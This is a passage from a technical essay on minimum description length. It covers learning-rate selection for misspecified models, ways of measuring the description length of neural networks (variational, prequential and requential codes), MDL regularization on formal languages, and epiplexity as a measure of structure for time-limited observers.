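McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that once the updated probabilities concentrate around one hypothesis, the learning rate has almost no effect on predictions, even when the model is misspecified. This fits the regression results, because hypercompression requires a mixture that stays spread over quite different hypotheses. It also means that predictions give hardly any information about which rate to choose in moderate or large samples where the probabilities concentrate.

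Recent work has made that choice look harder. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) notes that existing methods of estimating the rate serve different goals. In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) compared five methods in a regression whose model left out a relevant input. As the sample grew from 100 to 5,000 points, SafeBayes chose rates that approached a constant, while a Bayesian form of cross-validation chose rates that fell roughly in proportion to $1/n$. When the rate falls that fast, the total weight of the data stops growing, so the prior never loses its influence. Ray and colleagues also proved that the rate must fall more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the average parameter value to stay equivalent to the best-fitting one in large samples.

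Another proposal was to choose the learning rate that makes data simulated from the updated model look most like the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that in the standard linear model with normal noise, this check cannot distinguish one rate from another at any sample size. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) offers a new method but also cites a 2023 comparison by Wu and Martin in which no method handled severe misspecification uniformly well.

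Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that a single learning rate cannot in general correct the uncertainty about every parameter. A false model may overstate the precision of one estimate and understate that of another, but changing the learning rate widens or narrows the uncertainty in both together. Other repairs replace the log loss with a measure that is less sensitive to outliers, but they may then converge on a different hypothesis. Jewson also observes that more data reduces the influence of the prior but generally doesn't cure misspecification. A better model class would remove many of these problems. In the regression experiment, letting the noise vary with the inputs would be enough, but the modeller would first have to think of doing so.

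### When the source changes

All these guarantees, including the Occam bound, assume that new data come from the same source as the old. Grünwald says that we can justify MDL, or any other form of Occam's razor, only if we make some assumption of this kind, even a very weak one. Unless future data share at least some regularities with past data, we can't expect any method of learning to work.

Suppose a fifth of the first 5,000 digits of a binary string are 1s, and we encode them with a code based on a biased coin. This saves about 1,390 bits compared with listing the digits, so the regularity is beyond doubt. If the source then changes, and four fifths of the next 5,000 digits are 1s, the same code takes about 9,610 bits to encode them, 4,610 more than listing them. The first half of the string is the same whether or not the source changes, so we cannot predict the change from that half's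 description length.

Once we have the whole string, we can detect the change by comparing description lengths. Using a single biased coin doesn't shorten the description, because half of all the digits are 1s. Using two coins and a switching point reduces it to about 7,245 bits, including 13 for the location of the switch and 12 for the two biases. This description includes the switch as part of the structure, but gives no information about whether there will be another.

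## How long is the description of a neural network?

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters, mostly weights, which training changes in small steps to improve the network's predictions. If the network outputs probabilities, its loss on the data, measured in bits, is the length $L(D\mid H)$ of the encoded data. Choosing $L(H)$, the length of the network's own description, is much harder. People usually store each weight as a 32-bit number, but counting all 32 bits for every weight gives absurd results in a two-part code.

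Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, considered how to send image labels to someone who already has the images. CIFAR-10, a standard collection, has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. Without a model, each label takes $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits, so all the labels take 166,000 bits. A network with a million weights takes 32 million bits to store, nearly 200 times as much. The two-part rule would therefore imply that the photographs don't help predict the labels, although good networks label over 90% of new photographs correctly.

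Most of the 32 bits are useless, because the last digits of a weight, like the later decimals of a coin's bias, mostly record accidents of the sample. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Requential Coding* that the best current methods can get down only to about 4 bits per weight without losing much performance. They also point out that a network with billions of weights must be highly compressible if it was trained on only a few examples, because one could send the examples and the random seed that set the initial weights, and let the receiver repeat the training. But the final weights don't make this short description easy to find.

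A good fit to the training data doesn't show that a network has learned anything. Image networks can reach 100% accuracy on randomly assigned training labels. Since random labels are almost certainly incompressible, describing the network's weights must take at least as many bits as the network saves on the labels.

### Noisy weights

In 1993 Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed a code that uses a trick called bits-back coding to account for how precise each weight needs to be. Suppose sender and receiver have agreed on 1,024 equally likely values for a weight, so that naming one takes 10 bits, and any of 64 neighboring values would work equally well. The sender can use 6 bits of an unrelated message to choose among the 64. Once the receiver has decoded the labels, they have all the data and can repeat the sender's calculation to find the same 64 values. The sender's choice then gives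 them the 6 bits of the other message, so the weight takes a net 4 bits.

In general, the two sides agree on a prior $\alpha$ over the weights, and the sender draws the weights from a distribution $\beta$ fitted to the data. The total length is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\left[L(D\mid\theta)\right], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) = \sum_\theta \beta(\theta)\log_2\frac{\beta(\theta)}{\alpha(\theta)}.$$

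The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode draws from $\beta$ with the code for $\alpha$. In the example, it is 4 bits. A weight that makes no difference can keep its prior distribution, which adds no bits. In this method, now called a variational code, training adjusts the center and spread of each weight's distribution to minimize the total description length.

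Blier and Ollivier found that this code compresses the labels, to 89,000 bits for CIFAR-10. When they assigned random labels to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the code ended up as long as a plain list of the labels, with no information left in the weights. But the networks that gave the shortest variational codes were small and not very accurate. On CIFAR-10, the best of them labeled at most two thirds of new photographs correctly.

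### Sending labels instead of weights

A prequential code, which predicts each item from the items before it, avoids describing the weights. Retraining a network after every label would take too long, so Blier and Ollivier worked in blocks. The sender encodes the first block of labels without a model. Both sides then train identical networks on that block, using the same random seed, and use them to encode and decode the second block. They retrain on both blocks for the third, and so on. By the end, the receiver has all the labels and can train the same final network as the sender.

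These are the results in thousands of bits. The rows for stored weights are lower bounds, because they leave out the encoded labels.

| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list of labels | 199 | 166 |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Compressed weights | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Variational | 22–24 | 89 |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The prequential code takes less than a tenth of a bit per label on MNIST and about 0.9 bits on CIFAR-10. Its networks also classified 99.5% of new MNIST images and 93.3% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly. Having many parameters therefore doesn't prevent compression, as long as the code doesn't have to list their values.

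Blier and Ollivier couldn't fully explain why the variational code did so much worse, even though its training minimizes description length directly. The optimization may have been poor, or the distributions they allowed for the weights may have been too simple. They tried several priors and got similar results.

Prequential codes can waste bits early on, because a large network can predict very badly after training on only a few examples, and the wasted bits stay in the total. On CIFAR-10, the best network was encoding new labels in fewer bits than the plain list after 1,000 images, but its total did not match the plain list's until 5,000. Switching between models during encoding reduces this waste.

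### The area above the final loss

The prequential length covers the labels and the network together. To estimate the network's share, researchers often subtract the length of the data under the final network. Suppose a language model reads six batches of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), predicting each batch before training on it. The losses are in bits per token:

| Batch | Loss when first read | Loss under the final model | Difference |
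|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Total bits | 26,800 | 18,000 | 8,800 |

The 8,800 bits are the area between the training loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. If training continued for another 94 batches at 3.0 bits per token, the prequential code would grow by 282,000 bits, but the area would stay the same. On random tokens the loss never falls, so the area is zero.

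*From Entropy to Epiplexity* gives two reasons why this estimate is only heuristic. The first concerns the theorem it relies on, which says that the complexity of the model equals the complexity of model and data together, minus the complexity of the data given the model, up to small terms. The figures used for those two quantities, 26,800 and 18,000 bits, are only upper bounds, and the difference between two upper bounds can be wrong in either direction. If the shortest joint description took 20,000 bits, the estimate would fall to 2,000. If the 26,800 were right but the data could be described in 15,000 bits given the model, it would rise to 11,800. The second reason is that even with the correct values, the theorem would show only that a short program for the network exists, and that program might take far too long to run.

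Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, give the area a more exact meaning. They call it the prequential regret, $L_{\text{preq}} - \hat L$, where $\hat L$ is the length of the training labels under the final network. Imagine keeping the images fixed, redrawing the labels from their source many times, and training a network each time with the same random seed. The resulting weights $\theta$ have some distribution, and its entropy $H(\theta\mid X)$ is the average length of the best code for them. Under one assumption, Yang and colleagues prove that

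$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{preq}} - \hat L] \;\ge\; H(\theta\mid X).$$

When training also involves random choices, bits-back coding recovers the bits that record those choices, and the bound applies to what remains.

The assumption is that someone who knew the exact final weights and how the training works could not give the training labels a higher probability than the final network does. This fails if the network fits the labels poorly, or if it memorizes them so strongly that the weights practically identify them. Yang and colleagues expect the assumption to hold when a network fits its training data almost perfectly and many different sets of labels lead to the same weights. They cannot check it directly, and it seems demanding, because changing even one label will usually change some weights slightly.

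They also derive a bound on errors on new data, but in its stated form it is too weak to be useful. The bound includes the number of bits needed to specify which examples were in the training set, about 39,000 for 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. A model could use that many bits to identify every test image and misclassify it, so the bound always allows a test error of 100%.

Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the depth, two training settings, the random seed and the sample of 15,000 images. They trained another 99 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. For each network, they compared the regret with the generalization gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data. Among the CIFAR-10 networks with training accuracy above 85%, the correlation was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in errors, and the rank correlation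 was 0.88. A competing estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with the gap in loss. On CIFAR-100 the correlations were similarly strong, apart from three networks with negative regret that had barely learned the training data.

The regret is evidently a useful predictor, and computing it requires no held-out data. But the correlation is weaker evidence that the regret measures the description length of the weights. The prequential code measures the loss on images that the network hasn't trained on yet, so it tests generalization throughout training. In these experiments, networks that had trained on over 40% of the images encoded the entire second half. Their loss on those images, minus the final training loss, is close to the generalization gap.

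### Requential coding

Qiu and colleagues replace the estimate with an actual code for a network. They observe that most of a prequential code specifies exactly which data the network trained on. A different sample from the same source would have produced a network that performs about as well, so a code for the network needn't include those bits.

Their method, requential coding, uses two networks. The student is the one to be described, and the teacher guides its training but is never sent. The teacher is typically a network of the same design that trains on real data. The code works as follows:

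1. Sender and receiver start with the same untrained student and the same random seed, so both can generate the same numbered list of samples from the student.
2. The sender selects one of these samples, using a rule that makes the selection equivalent to a random draw from the teacher.
3. The sender transmits the number of the sample, and the receiver regenerates it.
4. Both train their copies of the student on the sample. They then repeat the process with the updated student and a teacher that has trained a little further.

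To illustrate the selection, let the student be a fair coin and the teacher a coin that gives a 1 with probability 1/5. If the sender accepts every 0 and one in four 1s, a fifth of the accepted tosses are 1s, as they would be in draws from the teacher. Sending one particular record of 10,000 tosses in the student's code takes 10,000 bits. With an efficient selection rule, sending some typical record from the teacher takes only about 2,781 bits, the KL divergence between the two coins for the whole batch, plus at most 28 bits. The 7,219 bits saved are those that counted as noise in the four-to-one string.

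If $Q_t$ is the teacher and $P_t$ the student at step $t$, the length of the code for the final student is approximately

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,P_t).$$

Once the student matches the teacher, each further batch takes only a few bits to encode, however random the data are. The total number of bits also doesn't depend directly on the number of weights.

The code is impractical for sending a network, because the sender would have to generate around $2^{\mathrm{KL}}$ samples at each step, or $2^{2781}$ for the batch of coin tosses. But we can find the length by training the student on samples drawn directly from the teacher and adding up the divergences. This takes a little over twice the computation of ordinary training.

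Qiu and colleagues tested the requential code on networks with 100 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens of text or image data. It used one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token than a prequential code, and its total length was below 4 bits per parameter. The prequential code was longer than a list of the weights at 32 bits each. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* also compares the two methods and finds that the area above the final loss is typically several times the requential length. The two methods usually rank datasets similarly, but this isn't guaranteed.

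At a given level of performance, larger networks had shorter codes, even as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold. The same was true of ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks. This fits Dwivedi and colleagues' finding that once a linear model has more coefficients than data points, extra coefficients add very little to its complexity. Qiu and colleagues caution that some of the advantage comes from the extra computation that larger networks use during coding, and that a better coding method might shorten the codes of small networks too.

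A shorter code also gives a better guarantee of performance on new data, through a version of the Occam bound for language models. Qiu and colleagues studied networks trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. Their codes took around 1 bit per parameter, or 0.05 bits per training token. Storing each weight in 4 bits would take 0.2 bits per token. The number of bits per parameter fell as the networks grew, so the guarantee became tighter. When they trained a network repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass, because the code then began to grow faster than the training loss fell.

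The method describes the student, which only approximates the teacher. It also requires a new training run, so it does not work on a finished set of weights alone. Finally, the code can only grow during training, although a network may forget some of what it learned early on, so the true description may be much shorter.

### Training for a short description

One could also train a network to have a short description, rather than measuring it after ordinary training. This requires a code for the weights, and the choice of code matters here too. For example, a code that gives short descriptions to networks with many zero weights won't shorten the description of a network whose weights follow some other pattern.

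Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, look for a code without this limitation for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They define a universal two-part code as one whose shortest description of any labels $Y$, given the inputs $X$, is at most a constant longer than that of any other two-part code. The constant may depend on the two codes but not on the data. Up to a constant, the shortest total is

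$$\min_f \left[K(f) - \log_2 P(Y\mid X, f)\right],$$

where $f$ ranges over all computable functions that assign probabilities to labels.

No single transformer can achieve this, because its fixed number of layers and limited input length restrict its running time and memory. Shaw and colleagues therefore consider a series of ever larger transformers. They prove that the weights can be encoded so that the shortest total description length approaches the universal one, up to a constant, as the limits on time and memory increase. The proof constructs weights that make a transformer imitate a universal computer, with the program stored in extra tokens before the input. The code then gives these weights a description about as long as the program.

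They also prove that a more practical, variational code has the same property. In this code, groups of weights share a prior made of several bell curves, which favors weights that cluster around a few values. The code's length changes smoothly with its settings, so standard training methods can try to minimize it.

The theorems concern only the shortest description, in the limit and up to a constant. They don't say how large the constant is for a real dataset, or whether training will find anything close to the minimum. Shaw and colleagues tested the second point with parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. They compared networks that started from random weights with one whose weights they had set by hand to compute parity:

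| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for weights | Bits for labels | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | – | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The objective favors the network that computes parity because its description is over 3,000 times shorter. But training from random weights ended far from that network, and the trained network did little better than guessing on strings of new lengths. In a simpler test with a two-layer network, the bell curves in the prior had merged into one, so the weights no longer clustered. Shaw and colleagues suggest that this is one likely cause of the failure.

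### Recovering known rules

Researchers know the correct rule for parity, so they can check whether the shortest description contains it. They can do the same with formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. For example, each string in the language $a^nb^n$ is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A network that predicts the next symbol has to count the a's to know when the b's should stop.

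*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) compares MDL with the usual penalties against overfitting. The L1 penalty adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, and L2 adds up their squares. Neither limits the information in a weight, because a tiny number with many digits can store a great deal. The paper's MDL code describes every unit and connection, and writes each weight as a fraction. The weight 0.02234, written as 1117/50,000, therefore has a longer description than 0.1, written as 1/10, even though it is smaller.

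They used recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry information forward. For each language, they had a network that gave every next symbol its correct probability. They put this network into a population of random ones and ran a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to networks and keeps those with better scores. The training data were 500 strings. The last four columns show how far the selected network's loss on test strings was above the best possible value:

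| Language | Bits, correct network | Bits, MDL network | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$ | 139 | 139 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| $a^nb^nc^n$ | 241 | 241 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Matched parentheses | 113 | 113 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Two kinds of brackets | 579 | 327 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
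| Simple English | 870 | 414 | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

(A value below zero is possible because the test set contains only a finite part of the language.)

The other methods replaced the correct network with larger ones that fitted chance features of the 500 strings. MDL kept the correct network, or one very close to it, for the first three languages. For the others it found much smaller networks, but these were not always correct. With two kinds of brackets, the MDL network saved 252 bits in the first part of the code and used only 9 more to encode the training strings, so its total was shorter than the correct network's. The test loss suggests that the correct network would need several thousand strings to give the shorter total. For the simple English grammar, the MDL network gave zero probability to something that the grammar allows.

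Abudy and colleagues repeated the comparison with the structure of the networks fixed, so that only the weights could change. MDL again did best overall, though for the two counting languages all the methods came within 0.2% of the best possible loss. They also took correct networks for three languages and trained them by gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. The test loss always rose, by up to about 4 percentage points, whether they used an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or none.

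Abudy and colleagues could not use gradient descent with MDL. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) explains that the L1 and L2 penalties change smoothly with the weights, but the length of a weight written as a fraction jumps up and down. Training under MDL therefore needs slower methods such as genetic algorithms, which don't always succeed. In 2022 Nur Lan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to train networks under MDL that learned several formal languages perfectly, but the search failed on the language with two kinds of brackets. Abudy and colleagues started each search with a correct network, so their results show that MDL tends to preserve a correct rule or a close approximation, but they don't show that a search would find one unaided.

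### Explaining a network's internals

Description length can also be used to judge explanations of how a trained network works. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, treat the network's behavior as the data and the explanation as the hypothesis. $L(H)$ is then the complexity of the explanation, and $L(D\mid H)$ is the number of bits needed to correct its errors. Researchers can inspect the network completely, so there is no noise to allow for. Gauderis and colleagues therefore set a limit on the error and look for the simplest explanation within it, instead of minimizing the sum. The limit applies to each part of the network separately, because an explanation that matches only the final outputs may describe a different mechanism. The complexity of an explanation depends on its language and on what its reader already knows. To avoid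 asking people to judge complexity, they propose an upper bound on it based on the network's structure, and they simplify that structure without changing what the network computes.

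## What counts as a regularity for an observer with limited computing time?

Kolmogorov complexity depends on a program's length, but not on its running time or how hard it is to find. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that turns a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that looks like coin tosses. Suppose a generator takes 2,000 bits to write down and expands a 128-bit seed into 10,000 digits. The generator and the seed together describe the digits in about 2,130 bits, so by the standard of $K(x)$ the digits are highly regular. But someone who sees only the digits can't use this regularity without finding the seed. Even if they knew the generator and tried a trillion seeds per second, they would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

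Cryptographers call a generator pseudorandom if no fast algorithm accepts its output noticeably more or less often than it accepts real coin tosses. An algorithm is fast if its running time is at most some fixed power of the seed's length $k$. The difference between the two acceptance rates, called the advantage, must shrink faster than $1/k^c$ for every $c$ as $k$ grows. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that this definition is equivalent to requiring that no fast algorithm can predict the next digit noticeably better than by guessing. The generator in JAX, a machine learning library, encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

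A time limit on the program that prints $x$ doesn't solve the problem, because the generator is fast. A time limit on sophistication, the length of the structural part of a string's description, doesn't work either. A universal computer that prints 0 when its time runs out halts on every input, so this one short program could serve as the hypothesis for every string.

### Logical depth

Charles Bennett brought running time into the theory in 1988 with logical depth, the number of steps that a nearly shortest program takes to print a string. The repeating string 0001… is shallow because a simple loop prints it, and the coin-toss string is shallow because its shortest program just lists the digits. A deep string has a short description that only a long computation can expand into the full string.

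Luís Antunes, Nihat Ay and their colleagues later proved that depth and sophistication are closely linked. Let $B(s)$ be the longest running time of any halting program of at most $s$ bits. This is a version of the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. Up to small errors in $s$, a string with $s$ bits of structure is one whose nearly shortest programs need about $B(s)$ steps.

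To see the connection, suppose a nearly shortest program for $x$ finishes within $B(i)$ steps, but not much sooner. We can state a time limit of $B(i)$ in about $i$ bits, by giving the program that runs for that long. A universal computer with this limit built in always halts, so it can serve as the hypothesis, with the short program for $x$ as its input. The structural part of $x$ then needs only about $i$ bits. (A full proof has to avoid counting these bits twice, because the program for $x$ already contains them.)

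This result makes sophistication look even less relevant to real observers, since no physical computer could produce a string with much structure in this sense. Depth also doesn't help with pseudorandom digits. They are shallow, like the repeating string, because computing them from the seed takes little time. The observer's difficulty is recovering the seed.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

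In January 2026 Marc Finzi, Shikai Qiu and colleagues proposed another measure in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They keep the two-part code but allow only programs that run within a time limit $T$. The best program is

$$P^\star = \underset{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}{\arg\min}\;\Big\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big]\Big\},$$

and its two parts give the two measures:

$$S_T(X) = |P^\star|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P^\star(X)\big].$$

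$X$ is a random source of data, and one draw from it is usually a whole dataset. The set $\mathcal{P}_T$ contains every program that can both sample from a probability distribution and compute the probability of any given string under it within the time limit. $|P|$ is the program's length in bits, and the expectation is the average length of the data when encoded using the program's distribution. The epiplexity $S_T$ (short for "epistemic complexity") measures structure, and the time-bounded entropy $H_T$ measures noise. If two programs tie, the definition uses the shorter one.

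For $n$ tosses of a fair coin, the best program is a short one that gives every string the same probability, so the epiplexity is a small constant and the entropy is about $n$ bits. For a source that produces 010101… or 101010… with equal probability, both are constant.

The generator fails the second requirement for $\mathcal{P}_T$. A program that contains the generator can draw samples quickly by picking a random seed. But to compute the probability of a particular string, it would have to find which seeds, if any, produce that string.

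### Pseudorandom digits as noise

Finzi and colleagues prove that pseudorandom output is almost entirely noise for fast observers. Let $G$ turn $k$ random bits into $n$ digits, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest advantage that any fast test has. Then for some constant $c$,

$$n - 2 - n\varepsilon < H_{\text{Poly}}(G) \le n + c, \qquad S_{\text{Poly}}(G) \le c + n\varepsilon,$$

where "Poly" means that the time limit can be any fixed power of the length.

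The proof turns any fast model $P$ of the digits into a test for randomness, which accepts a string if $P$'s code saves at least $t$ bits on it. By the counting argument for short codewords, the test accepts coin tosses with probability at most $2^{-t}$. Since the test is fast, it accepts the generator's output with probability at most $2^{-t}+\varepsilon$. Adding up these probabilities for $t = 1, 2, \ldots, n$ shows that the average saving is at most $1 + n\varepsilon$ bits, so $H_{\text{Poly}}$ is nearly $n$. The shortest total can't exceed $n + c$, because the program for a fair coin is always available, so almost nothing is left for the epiplexity.

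If we apply this to the generator with a 128-bit seed and ignore $\varepsilon$, at least 9,998 of the 10,000 bits count as noise. A deterministic program thus turns 128 bits of noise into almost 10,000. Shannon entropy cannot increase in this way, because it does not depend on how hard the seed is to find.

The theorem applies only when the seed is random. If we fix the seed, $X$ is always the same string, and a fast program can store the seed and give the string probability 1, which reduces the total to about 2,130 bits. The digits then count as regular again under the definition, although an observer who doesn't have the seed is no better off. The time limit applies to running the program, not to finding it. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) accordingly describes epiplexity as a static quantity that measures the structure available in principle, regardless of how anyone learns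 it.

### How much structure is guaranteed

The definition would be of little use if every source had low epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some sources grows at least in proportion to $\log n$. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. Cryptography and pseudorandom generators depend on them, but nobody has proved that they exist.

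The proof uses a source that outputs a random string $x$ followed by a scrambled string computed from $x$ and a hidden key. A program that stores the key can predict the scrambled part perfectly. Any one short program can predict it well for only a negligible fraction of keys, because otherwise the program could be used to help break the scrambling. There are so few short programs that, for at least one key, none of them predicts well, and the best program for that key must be longer.

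"Negligible" means that the fraction is smaller than one over any power of the key's length. The argument can therefore rule out only a number of programs that grows like some power of that length, which limits it to programs of logarithmic length. For a million digits, the logarithm is about 20 bits. The proof also doesn't identify which key works. The evidence that data can have a lot of epiplexity comes from experiments with neural networks.

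### Three cellular automata

Finzi and colleagues trained transformers of different sizes and looked for the one that gave the shortest two-part code at each level of computation. They mostly used requential coding to measure the network's description length.

One set of data came from elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, where the next value of a cell depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbors. There are 256 possible rules. The networks saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. These were the results for three rules, on 100 million tokens of output:

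| Rule | New value of a cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbor | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbor's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbor is 1 | High | Almost none |
| 54 | Its own value, flipped if either neighbor is 1 | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, the pattern moves one place to the right at each step and every digit flips. After 48 steps the flips have cancelled out, so the network only has to learn a shift, and its loss drops quickly. The loss hardly fell under rule 30, and fell slowly throughout training under rule 54. The formulas for rules 30 and 54 are the same except that the cell and its left neighbor swap roles, so a tiny change in the formula can determine whether the network finds structure in the data.

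These results don't quite match the formal definition. Simulating 48 steps of 64 cells takes 3,072 updates, far fewer operations than the smallest network uses on one example. A short program that applies the rule would therefore fit well within the time limit, so all three rules should have low epiplexity and low entropy. The experiment instead measures how much a transformer learns when it has to predict the final row directly. The definition allows for this, because one can replace $\mathcal{P}_T$ with a narrower class, such as the networks that a given training method can reach. But the observer is then a particular kind of network rather than any observer with a given amount of time.

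### Structure beyond the generating rule

A second experiment with rule 54 gave the networks a way to use the simple rule. The networks now had to predict the row after 64 steps. Some again predicted it directly, while others first wrote out every fourth row along the way.

With little computation, the networks that predicted directly gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose as computation increased. The researchers think these networks were learning about gliders, small patterns that travel along the row, and what happens when they collide. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better. Both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because these networks had learned the rule itself. Networks with only two, four or eight stages had no advantage over direct prediction.

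An observer with less time can thus need a longer description than one with more. Finzi and colleagues use this to define emergence. In an emergent system, both observers find about the same amount of structure in one step, but over many steps the one with less time finds more, by a margin that grows without limit as the system gets larger. They suspect that Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton with many kinds of moving pattern, fits this definition, but they haven't proved it.

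Mathematics may be a similar case. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* (2025) points out that a short program could list all theorems by checking every possible string for a valid proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. An observer without time to run it would probably do better with a longer program that stores recurring results and techniques.

Hidden information can also require a predictor to learn more than the source contains. The author of a murder mystery can choose the murderer and then invent the clues, but a reader has to work out the murderer from the clues. In one experiment, the data were the result of running rule 30 for four steps on a row of 32 cells, and the network saw the starting row with up to five cells hidden. The final loss matched the number of hidden bits, which is the best possible. The computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially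 with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the network tried every possibility and eliminated those that didn't fit. The epiplexity also rose with each hidden cell.

Another experiment used random Markov chains with eight symbols. Each example contained the chain's table of transition probabilities, with the entries for some symbols missing, followed by 512 symbols from the chain. The network could read the known probabilities from the table but had to estimate the missing ones from the symbols it had already seen. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when all or none of it was, because the network then needed both to read the table and to estimate probabilities. The program that generated the data never estimates a probability, so the network learned a procedure that the program didn't contain.

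### The order of the data

In classical theory, describing $X$ and then $Y$ takes the same amount of information as describing $Y$ and then $X$, up to small terms. This no longer holds when computing time is limited. If $X$ is a random string of length $n$ and $Y$ is the result of applying a one-way permutation to it, $Y$ is easy to predict from $X$, but $X$ is hard to predict from $Y$. Finzi and colleagues prove that the total time-bounded entropy is then larger when $Y$ is described first, by more than any fixed multiple of $\log n$.

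One experiment used chess games from Lichess to test the effect of order on structure. In one version of the data, the moves came before the final board position, so the network could work out the position by following the moves. In the other version, the position came first, so the network had to predict moves that would lead to it. With enough computation, the board-first version had both higher entropy and higher epiplexity. With little computation, there was no difference, perhaps because small networks learned only surface statistics that both versions share.

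They then trained networks with 10 million parameters further on two new tasks, using 50,000 examples for each. The networks from both versions did about equally well on chess puzzles, but those trained on the board-first data were clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much. This is consistent with their having learned more about positions, although it is a single comparison on two tasks. The board-first data were also harder to predict, so choosing the version with the lower training loss wouldn't have selected the more useful one.

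### Text and images

Finzi and colleagues also compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small grayscale images, using networks of up to 160 million parameters. The text had the most epiplexity and the images the least. More than 99% of the information in the images was noise, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. The researchers suggest that the text's higher epiplexity helps explain why training on text improves performance on such a wide range of other tasks.

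For larger datasets, they used published scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and the number $D$ of training tokens. In these laws, the part of the loss that depends on the data falls like $(D_0/D)^\beta$, where $D_0$ and $\beta$ are constants for each kind of data. If the epiplexity is the area between the loss curve and the final loss, and computation is unlimited, then a dataset of $\mathcal{D}$ tokens has an epiplexity of

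$$S_\infty = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,D_0^{\beta}\,\mathcal{D}^{1-\beta}.$$

The formula gives nats, which we convert to bits by multiplying by 1.44. With the constants in the paper, a trillion tokens give roughly these figures, in billions of bits:

| Data | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 90 | 2,660 |
| Images, as 32 × 32 learned codes | 14 | 4,800 |
| Video, as 16 × 16 × 16 learned codes | 7.5 | 1,660 |
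| Images, as 32 × 32 pixels | 5 | 3,330 |

Text has by far the highest estimate of structure, about 11 gigabytes, but even there structure makes up only about 3% of the total. Learned codes, which replace patches of an image with entries from a codebook, give images a higher estimate than pixels do. So the comparison depends partly on how the data are divided into tokens.

The area above the final loss is also an imperfect measure of structure. Text scores highly largely because its $\beta$ is small, so its loss keeps falling slowly for a long time. That could be because text contains a great deal to learn or because transformers learn it inefficiently, and loss curves alone can't distinguish the two.

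### Dependence on the observer

Finzi and colleagues list several possible sources of error in their estimates, including the use of one architecture and one training method. They think these errors are usually too small to change which of two datasets has more epiplexity if the gap is large. That seems reasonable for text and pixels, but the choice of network can matter a lot. For rule 54, letting the network write out intermediate rows made most of the structure disappear. More generally, $S_T$ can be unstable because it is the length of one best program. If two programs of very different lengths give almost the same total, a small change in the data or the time limit can switch the result from one to the other.

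A larger observer doesn't always find more regularity. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) studied language models that learn from problems written by another model. As the model solving the problems got larger, the measured learnable information first rose and then fell.

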